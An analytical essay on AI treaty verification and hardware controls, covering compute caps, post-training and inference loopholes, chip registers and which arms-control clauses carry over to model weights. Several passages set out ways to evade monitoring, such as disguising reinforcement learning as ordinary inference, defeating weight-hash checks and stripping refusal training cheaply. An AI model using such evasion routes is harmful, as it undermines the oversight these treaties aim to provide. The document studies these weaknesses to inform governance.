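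The model's standard for successful monitoring, that cheating brings no net gain on average, is also much weaker than MIRI's researchers would accept. At the start of the pause, monitoring that just meets this standard would leave a secret advance with a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 5% would take about 4.5 times as much monitoring as the countries in the example are willing to buy. A government that believed a single successful secret advance could be catastrophic would value monitoring more highly than Gan's figures allow, but it would also need far more of it.

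Gan takes the growth in computing power as given, although a treaty could slow it. If neither country added chips during the pause, this growth would not shorten the time the follower needs to catch up. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, include caps on chip production.

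## Hardware limits after a model is trained

All of these limits apply before or during training. Anyone who later gets the weights needs far fewer chips to run or modify the model than the developer needed to train it, so chip controls become much less effective. How much less depends on what the user wants to do with the model.

### Training, modifying and running one model

MIRI puts the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or two operations for each of the 37 billion weights the model uses. The training computation could therefore have generated about 40 trillion tokens.

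The table compares several tasks on 16 H100s, the largest set of chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. It uses the draft's rate of about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip.

| Task | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | About 6 years |
| Post-train it up to the draft's cap | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Fine-tune it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 2 minutes |
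| Generate a 1,000-token answer | 7.4 × 10¹³ | Seconds |

Someone who only wants to remove a model's trained refusal of harmful requests probably needs roughly the amount of computation in the third row, about 1/4,500 of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft's reporting duty begins.

The user also needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the user needs at least nine to hold the weights.

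A newer model of almost the same size also needs far more chips to train than to run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion weights, of which it uses 33 billion per token. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 B200s, or nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents. Four B200s could hold the finished model in memory at one byte per weight.

Leading open-weight models have since become much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them per token, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Each token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP, almost three times as much as with DeepSeek-V3. The weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, slightly too much for 16 H100s. For Kimi K3, which has the same number of weights, SemiAnalysis'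 *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 64 or more chips as the recommended setup.

An unmonitored user could still run a trained model. The draft measures a cluster only by its computing speed, on the grounds that memory matters less. That is reasonable for training, but memory often determines whether someone can run a large model. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as the H100 and has 141 GB of memory. Sixteen H200s therefore count as 16 H100-equivalents but have about 2.26 terabytes of memory, enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro at half a byte per weight. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version of K3 with most weights compressed to 2.5 bits, runs on one server with eight H200s. Compression this strong usually makes a model somewhat worse.

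According to the proposal, the agency might have to lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, slightly too little to hold DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight, but the server that runs the compressed K3 would remain exempt. The agency could cover that server by limiting memory as well as speed, though people could still run a large model slowly from a server's ordinary memory.

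### The cap on further training

If Anyone Builds It concedes in its notes that it is not feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Its proposed treaty instead aims to prevent large changes to those models. The treaty caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP per run, a tenth of the limit for other training, and counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Without the lower cap, a developer could take a model already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and use up to another 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it.

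The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters does little to enforce the post-training cap. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the main training limit but only about 73 days to reach the post-training cap. If their owner secretly ran them for a year, the run would use five times the permitted computation. For the cap to take two years to reach, the agency would have to monitor every cluster larger than 1.6 H100s.

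In practice the work would take longer, partly because training needs more memory than inference. A common method stores corrections and running averages as well as the weights, which takes about 16 bytes per weight. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 10.7 terabytes, the combined memory of 134 H100s. But a developer can avoid needing most of this memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of added ones, a method called LoRA.

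LMSYS (2026), a group that builds software for running models, trained Kimi K3 with LoRA in a 12-hour reinforcement learning run. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 43.3% to 76.7%, a gain of about ten of the 30 questions. K3 can probably beat 43% if it has room to reason at length, so the run may not have given it any new ability. But it shows that people outside the company that developed K3 can train a model of this size.

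The cap also permits a good deal of training. For example, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 on 450 billion more tokens, or 3% of the amount used in its original training. And because the cap applies to each run, a developer might stop at 9 × 10²² FLOP and start another run from the result. The draft's definition of a training run does not settle whether the two would count together. Negotiators could fix this by applying the cap to all training of a model since the treaty took effect, although the developer's report would be the only evidence of training on unmonitored chips.

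### When running a model is part of training it

Post-training can now greatly improve a finished model, mainly through reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro's extra post-training included reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Without new pre-training, the model's score on a composite index from Artificial Analysis rose from about 44 to about 55, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). The gain was smaller on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, where the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

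A rollout is a model's attempt at a task. Generating rollouts is inference, because the weights stay fixed during the attempt. The training software adjusts the weights only after a program or another model has scored a batch of rollouts, and the updated model then generates the next batch.

Generating a token takes two operations per active weight and learning from it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer uses every attempt. It takes a much larger share of the time because the model writes each attempt one token at a time and the chips often wait for data from memory. If the chips perform a tenth as many operations per second during generation as during training, generation takes 77% of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on practical experience, also finds that reinforcement learning spends most of its running time generating attempts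 (rollouts). On these assumptions, 16 H100s would need about eight months to reach the cap through reinforcement learning, rather than 73 days.

Even so, the cap allows a lot of practice. For a model that uses 104 billion weights per token, 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 12 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 40,000 attempts in each of 300 subjects.

A developer could fit more training under the cap by moving the inference outside the declared run. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so the operations spent on rollouts should presumably count towards the cap. But the developer could have the model write eight attempts at each task as part of its ordinary use, then fine-tune it on the best one. Of every 22 operations, 16 would go into writing the attempts and six into fine-tuning. If the developer declared only the fine-tuning, it would report 27% of the computation.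 The draft sets no limit on the rest, because running an existing model is legal.

Inspectors would have trouble distinguishing this kind of training from ordinary inference by examining the hardware. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which a small group of machines updates the weights and a larger group generates the attempts. The scoring programs can run on a separate cluster. Most of the AI chips in such a run do only inference, so inspectors who use power measurements to look for the pauses when weights are updated would probably classify those chips as harmless.

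Restricting the links between chips would also help less. In a cluster like Mellum2's, only the small training group needs fast links among its chips. The others need an updated copy of the weights from time to time, and a 25-gigabit-per-second link can deliver all of DeepSeek-V3's weights in less than four minutes. An agency could still slow the training group, but it would first have to work out which machines were in that group.

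Rollouts still differ from a commercial service in some ways. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the training software sends rollout requests in planned batches, while customers' requests arrive when customers choose. Training tasks also recur, and the operator cares more about when the whole batch finishes than how quickly each answer arrives. The model changes repeatedly during reinforcement learning, whereas a commercial service typically uses the same model for many requests.

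Changing weights are probably the most useful sign of training. Inspectors could hash the weights on the inference chips and check whether they changed from hour to hour. An operator could defeat this check by generating all the attempts with one fixed version of the model and training on them later, but the model would then learn less efficiently because it would be training on an outdated version's answers.

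### Reasoning in place of training

A user can also get better results from a model without changing its weights, by letting it reason longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best result. A 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. LMSYS measured about 113 tokens per second for a single user of Kimi K3. At that speed, 100,000 tokens take about 15 minutes, a short wait for someone with one hard question.

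Long reasoning requires more computation for every answer, whereas training is done once. A billion answers of 100,000 tokens each would take 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Long reasoning is therefore most attractive to people with a few valuable questions, who also need the fewest chips.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three sets of rules based on training computation: the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, and Britain's emerging code of practice. None places any duty on inference. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

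Ansari offers the figures as a possibility, not a measurement. If they were generally true and danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, longer reasoning would use up the MIRI draft's whole safety margin without any illegal training. But the gain surely varies between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when the user can check the answers easily, as with a computer program that either works or crashes, and much less when the model lacks a fact it needs.

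Scher and colleagues at MIRI recognise the problem and point to OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs. They are especially worried that a sudden discovery could make much better use of inference or fine-tuning and undermine their agreement with little warning. They argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control inference as well as training. They add that this "would require more invasive measures", which their agreement does not include.

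That choice made more sense in August 2025, when the drafters thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 suggest that the best closed models now speed up AI research considerably. An inspector who finds a model writing code would have to judge what the code is for, which is much harder than establishing whether a training run took place. The drafters warn that such checks could become more expensive, or even impossible, as models improve.

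Governments could require the companies that host models to monitor or control their use. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or control inference and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. Providers count the tokens in each request, identify account holders and limit how fast customers can use a model, and they can suspend access. None of the 20 would be adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself. The assessment covers commercial services, so most of these controls would not reach a person who runs downloaded weights on private hardware.

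### How much can a few chips do?

Hardware still limits what people can do with a stolen or downloaded model. It limits the amount of work more than the number of loaded copies, because one loaded copy can handle many conversations at once.

If an H100 runs DeepSeek-V3 at a tenth of its training speed, it generates about 1,350 tokens per second. Sixteen H100s could then sustain about 430 conversations at once, at 50 tokens per second each, and a company with 100,000 H100s could sustain 2.7 million. The assumed speed is probably not too optimistic, since LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens per second per chip with the much larger Kimi K3, though on a carefully tuned system.

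Extra chips mostly let a model handle more conversations at once and do less to speed up any one of them. LMSYS raised K3's speed for a single user from 113 to about 423 tokens per second by training a small model to draft tokens for K3 to check. A user with a small cluster may therefore get an answer about as soon as a company with a huge one.

The table estimates the chips needed for four uses of a model like DeepSeek-V3. The volumes of work are invented. Reading text takes less chip time than writing it because a chip can process many tokens of an existing text together, so the third row uses the full training speed.

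| Use | Assumed volume | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one organisation's network | 20 conversations at once | 9, to hold the weights |
| Run a large team of AI researchers | 10,000 conversations at once | About 370 |
| Read the messages of 100 million people | 5,000 tokens per person per day | About 430 |
| Persuade people individually on a mass scale | 1 million conversations at once | About 37,000 |

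Chip controls offer almost no protection against the first use. A criminal group could run the model on an unmonitored cluster and try again whenever an attack failed. Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro before publishing it, but this made only a modest difference. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data. According to a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, this lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing exploits from 90.5% to 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five.

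One conversation with a model may also be enough to help someone design a biological or chemical weapon. But for these weapons, as for nuclear weapons, controls on materials and equipment do more than a limit on chips.

Hardware limits help most against mass persuasion. A secret site with 37,000 H100s would draw about 37 megawatts, and intelligence agencies could probably trace it. Mass surveillance needs few enough chips to run at a hidden site, but a government would hardly need to hide one, because the draft allows parties to run existing models at declared sites and its inspectors look for prohibited training, not abuses of legal software.

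The team of AI researchers is the hardest case for the draft. It needs 370 H100s, more than 20 times the unmonitored limit, so its owner would have to declare the cluster. But a cluster of that size is well below what outsiders can reliably find. With a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the team would need about 1,000 H100s. The researchers would also need chips for their experiments, though many of the experiments could be small. If a hidden team found better methods, it could use them to train more capable models within the draft's limits.

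## Which treaty clauses survive on hardware

Chip controls could not reliably stop a hidden team with a few hundred chips, but against larger projects they can still do much of what the older treaties did. The table rates whether ten clauses from earlier agreements survive when applied to model weights and to chips. A clause is rated as surviving if inspectors could enforce it today at sites with thousands of chips, and as surviving for a limited time if better algorithms or a single leak would defeat it even when every party obeyed.

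| Original clause | Condition it needs | Result for weights | Result for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and inventory (NPT safeguards, CWC) | The item cannot multiply | Does not survive: the count misses secret copies | Survives |
| Transfer licensing (NPT, Montreal Protocol) | The sender gives up what it sends | Survives for a limited time: until one copy leaks | Survives |
| Production monitoring (1987 missile treaty) | There are few producers | Survives for a limited time: it covers training but not copying | Survives |
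| Facility inspection (NPT safeguards, CWC) | The activity needs a site that inspectors know about | Survives for a limited time: until a copy leaves the site | Survives |
| Witnessed destruction (CWC) | The owner has no copy to restore | Does not survive | Survives |
| Trade limits on non-parties (Montreal Protocol) | Outsiders depend on members for supply | Does not survive: outsiders can download published weights | Survives |
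| Fixed numerical limit (1974 test treaty) | The same quantity keeps the same effect | Does not survive: capability has no stable unit | Survives for a limited time |
| Production phase-down (Montreal Protocol) | Harm falls when output falls | Does not survive: copying needs no factory | Survives for a limited time |
| Quota on the quantity held (nuclear arms treaties, CWC) | The holder cannot make more at will | Does not survive | Survives for a limited time |
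| Return of supplied items on withdrawal (UN Resolution 1887) | The state no longer has what it returns | Does not survive | Survives for registered chips |

### Clauses that carry over to chips

A register of chips can stay accurate because chips do not multiply. Its main weakness is the chips that already exist when the treaty starts. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping declared chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under control, and finding hidden chips. They expect the third task to fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous. But if the agency tracks all new chips, it needs to search only when the treaty begins, because the number of hidden chips can then only fall. If a tenth of 100,000 hidden chips failed each year, about 59,000 would still work after five years. Better algorithms could easily make up for that loss, so the agency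 could not just wait for the hidden chips to wear out.

Transfer licensing works because a chip has to be shipped to its new owner, and customs officers can stop it on the way. The ozone parties added licensing to their treaty in 1997, after smugglers had begun selling large amounts of banned refrigerants. According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, both imports and exports now require a licence. Officials can therefore compare import records with export records, and an AI agency could do the same using chips' serial numbers.

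The main weakness of licensing is that an owner can rent a chip to someone abroad without moving it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing this with the checks banks use against money laundering. Cloud companies would have to confirm the identity of large customers, record how those customers planned to use the chips and report suspicious activity. To show that governments take such rules seriously, the paper cites the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024. The case also shows that a large, closely regulated bank can fail to follow the rules. A customer could also use a front company, as Huawei's suppliers did with TSMC.

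Production monitoring depends on there being few chip factories, and its main weakness is that their number may grow. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call the present concentration temporary because Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to catch up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could build their own chip industries and remove this means of control. A new factory in a member country would only add a site to inspect, so the danger comes from secret factories and those outside the treaty.

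Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. One could become feasible if simpler chips were enough to train a dangerous model, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. If tracking failed, *If Anyone Builds It* suggests banning all production of new AI chips. Inspectors would then only have to check that factories were not making AI chips, but the ban would also prevent all legal uses of new chips.

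Inspection works at large sites because thousands of chips doing one job usually need a building with a large power supply. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, more physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. Chips that report their own location still need better protection against tampering.

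The main obstacle to inspection is secrecy, especially at military and intelligence sites. *If Anyone Builds It* would let the agency use less intrusive methods there, and it concedes that some parties may find this unfair. It also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory, unless the council changes the number. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100s need. In a country with a tenth of those data centres, 20 inspections would reach only 0.7% to 2% of them each year, so inspectors would need good tips to choose the right ones.

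Destroying a chip in front of inspectors is final because its owner has no copy to restore. The main weakness of a clause requiring this is its cost. Replacing the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would cost more than $600 billion at about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025. The American government could take chips for a public purpose, but the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners.

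*If Anyone Builds It* considers destroying existing chips, which would lengthen breakout time because a violator would first have to make new ones, a slow and conspicuous process. It argues that inspectors can track chips and check their use, so the longer breakout time is not clearly worth the loss of the chips. Destruction is therefore most useful for surplus chips, illegal clusters and the chips of a country that leaves the treaty.

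### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Trade limits on non-parties work if outsiders need chips that only members can supply. The ozone treaty's original trade clause, UNEP's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the listed gases from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The parties later banned exports to non-parties too. Outsiders therefore lost both customers and suppliers, and a company could not escape the controls by moving its factory to a non-party and selling the gas back to members. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

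*If Anyone Builds It* copies only half of this arrangement. Under its draft treaty, an agency would normally refuse sales of AI chips to non-parties. The draft does not ban members from buying chips from non-parties, though members would have to report the shipments. This omission would matter if China stayed outside the treaty and paid for new factories by exporting chips.

The draft also restricts sales of ordinary chips, though less strictly. Members would need the agency's permission to sell non-parties any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, even if the chip is unrelated to AI. Manufacturers reached that level around 2011, and many everyday products now contain such chips. The rule would give non-parties a strong reason to join, but also to build their own factories.

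The main weakness of trade limits is that a country can benefit from chips it does not own. The ozone negotiators faced a similar problem. Their trade clause covered products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. The treaty also included a provision for considering a ban on products made with the gases but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible. Customs officers can look for servers, which contain chips, but a model's weights and answers are made with chips and do not contain them. A non-party that could not buy a server could still download a published model or use a hosted one.

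### Limits that weaken with time

A limit in FLOP needs updating as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests did not have this problem, because a kiloton of explosive force stayed the same as weapons improved.

Limits on computing would probably do little to slow the research that weakens the cap, since around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took little computing power to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that a quarter of the 36 innovations it catalogued needed almost no computation to test. Many of these only did the same mathematics more efficiently.

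Future innovations may be easier to restrict. Among past innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A limit on chips might then slow research noticeably. The MIRI cap on training would do less because it applies to each run, and a researcher could spread 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments over many smaller runs. Barnett adds that researchers with few chips might concentrate on ideas that need little computation to test.

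A phase-down of chip production, modelled on the Montreal Protocol, would also lose its effect over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments agree on production quotas for powerful AI chips and license manufacturers to produce within them. Inspectors would compare the record of each batch of wafers with the factory's output and shipments. The proposal draws on the American government's annual quotas for controlled drugs and on OPEC, which coordinates production among oil exporters. OPEC is a discouraging model because its members have often exceeded their quotas.

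A phase-down works well for ozone-depleting gases because a tonne does the same damage whenever it is released. But chips remain useful for years, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with them. In a hypothetical example, the world starts with chips equivalent to 20 million H100s and has been making another 10 million a year. A treaty cuts annual production by 2 million each year until it reaches zero in year five. Chips last five years, and a fifth of the original stock wears out each year.

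The last two columns multiply the stock by gains in algorithmic efficiency, to show its capacity in terms of the methods available at the start. One assumes that efficiency triples each year, roughly the rate Barnett cites. The other assumes that it grows 1.4 times a year, about the rate that would remain if a research ban cut effort to a tenth and progress fell with the square root of effort.

| Year | Chips made (millions) | Stock at year end (millions) | Capacity if efficiency triples yearly | Capacity if efficiency grows 1.4 times yearly |
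|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 24 | 72 | 34 |
| 2 | 6 | 26 | 234 | 51 |
| 3 | 4 | 26 | 702 | 71 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 1,944 | 92 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 4,860 | 108 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 8,748 | 90 |

Production falls every year and reaches zero in year five. The stock of chips grows at first, because the world still makes more chips than it loses, then returns to its starting size that year. Even with the slower algorithmic progress, the stock's capacity is by then more than five times its starting capacity, and it doesn't fall below its starting capacity until the last chips wear out in year nine. A separate cap on training would still limit any one model, but the world could do far more work with all its models combined.

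The phase-down would still leave less capacity than continuing to make 10 million chips a year, so it could gain time. It would work better alongside a limit on research or the destruction of older chips. The quota would also have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips. A factory that replaced 10 million H100s with 5 million B200s, each about 2.3 times as fast, would make half as many chips but deliver 15% more computing power.

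The ozone treaty has separate control articles for ten groups of substances, according to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Negotiators could also borrow this feature, setting a faster phase-down for chips suited to training than for chips that can only run finished models (inference). However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inference-only chips among the technologies that engineers still need to develop. Reinforcement learning would also remain a problem, because most of its computation is inference.

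### Clauses that fail for weights

Verified elimination fails for weights because one undeclared copy could replace all the deleted ones. A rule requiring a country to return supplied models when it leaves a treaty would fail for the same reason. The NPT lets a state leave on three months' notice and does not require it to give back what it bought as a member. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. In 2009 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1887 to make this harder. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, the resolution urged suppliers to insist that safeguards continue on imported material and technology even if a buyer ends its agreement with the IAEA.

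Suppliers should also have the right to demand the return of any plutonium or enriched uranium the buyer produced with the supplier's technology. The closest AI equivalent would be a model the buyer trained on imported chips. A government leaving the agreement could return every chip and still keep the model on a portable drive.

The rule does work for chips, which *If Anyone Builds It* would require a departing country to remove or disable. Its main weakness is that it needs cooperation from a government that has already decided to leave. The drafters therefore suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's data centres, or chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries.

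Governments could also place important data centres in third countries, where the host could seize them if their owner left the treaty. This needs no new chip technology, unlike the other two options. But few governments would want another state to control the computers that their companies and public services depend on.

Quotas on model copies fail because a state can exceed them with almost no effort. The CWC lets a state keep up to one tonne of its most dangerous chemicals for research and protection, and the 1991 START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 nuclear warheads each. Exceeding the START limit required building another warhead, whereas a state with a quota of ten model copies could make an eleventh within hours and delete it before the next inspection. Negotiators could instead limit the chips a country may use to run its models. This would restrict how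 much work the models could do, although the same chips would do more as methods improved.

### What the drafts offer instead

With hosted access, customers have permission to use a model but don't possess a copy, so the provider can suspend a customer, block a dangerous kind of request or switch the model off. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the American government used the last option in June 2026, taking two models out of use worldwide for 18 days. Rasser wants options between that and doing nothing. Hosted access makes them possible, but only for models whose weights remain private, and customers can still distill a hosted model by training another model on its answers.

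Guarded custody keeps closed weights inside a monitored data centre but does not cover copies that left before monitoring began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that developers could train models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement, a protection that would remain in the weights when they are copied. The report considers this probably feasible for the systems of its time after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Anyone with the weights could also try to remove the refusal through further training.

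Revisable limits let an agency respond to better algorithms. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests to decide when to change the limit. If a new model matched last year's best model with a third of the computation, the panel could lower the limit to a third of its previous level. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's computing threshold without the full legislative process. But a lower limit would not remove models that developers had already trained legally, and the panel could not take account of methods that a secret project had discovered.

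### Are the surviving clauses enough?

Critics of a nuclear-style treaty first object that companies have a financial incentive to oppose it. No company lobbies for the right to build a nuclear weapon, because it earns nothing, while many companies expect to earn a great deal from more capable AI. Horowitz and Kahn argue that export controls on such a widely useful technology also encourage others to develop substitutes. Defenders reply that a ban would make a forbidden model less profitable, because its owner would have to keep it secret, and that treaty members could still use their chips for legal work. This is a good answer to concerns about cheating once a treaty exists, but companies with billions at stake could still persuade governments not to sign one.

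The number of developers is a weaker objection, at least for now. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only hundreds are critical to developing the most capable models. Most of those people need large clusters, which governments can find. The objection will grow stronger as AI systems do more of the research and useful training runs need fewer chips.

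The most serious dispute is over how many violations a treaty can tolerate. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Because there are only nine today, many people consider the NPT a success, even though India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since it opened for signature. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, and on that view even one failure would be too many.

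Suppose ten secret projects start over the life of a treaty and inspectors have a 90% chance of stopping each one in time. The chance of stopping all ten is only 35%. To raise it to 90%, inspectors would need about a 99% chance of stopping each project, which is unrealistic today because clusters can be hidden. As Koopmanschap and Barten put it, if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only the computing power that governments choose to show. However, a treaty might deter most projects from starting, and if only one started, inspectors would still have a 90% chance of stopping it.

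Stricter limits also make cheating more rewarding. The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If one of them had secretly added 300, it would have had 19% more than its rival. In a world without nuclear weapons, 300 warheads would give a country a monopoly. A ban on superintelligence is closer to this second case if the first country to build it would gain lasting power over the others.

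Horowitz and Kahn doubt that AI works this way. They argue that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old nuclear weapon changes a country's position. Their argument is a reason to reject the nuclear comparison, but it also weakens the demand for near-zero violations. If a slightly better model gives only a slight advantage, a treaty can miss some violations and still be useful. The critics' case is therefore strongest against people who share MIRI's view of the danger.

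Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies help countries that want to cooperate on using a technology safely, but they are not designed to find a government's secret training run, so they could complement a hardware treaty but not replace it.

Governments must also want restraint. The NPT let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while a strict AI treaty would require the United States and China to stop pursuing the most capable systems. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is still the rational choice for both countries. Daley warns, however, that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

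Defenders of hardware controls can argue for a delay rather than a permanent ban. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up, and say the question is how to use that time. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the American government needs more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Even a few years could let researchers improve safety methods and security teams repair computer systems. The delay would be much less useful if governments used it only to prepare for a faster race.

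The technology for strict enforcement is not ready. Ansari finds that the main international proposals depend on mechanisms such as tamper-resistant meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, which do not yet work well enough for governments to rely on. An early treaty would therefore have to depend on inspectors and on switching off any clusters they could not verify, which would be expensive.

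On the present evidence, the surviving clauses could delay large training runs by governments that join, probably for several years, but could not give the near-certainty that MIRI's view of the danger requires. Waiting for better verification technology would also leave more capable models in circulation, because developers keep publishing them. A treaty that began in August 2025 would have left DeepSeek-V3 in circulation, while one that began in December 2026 would also leave Kimi K3.1 Pro.
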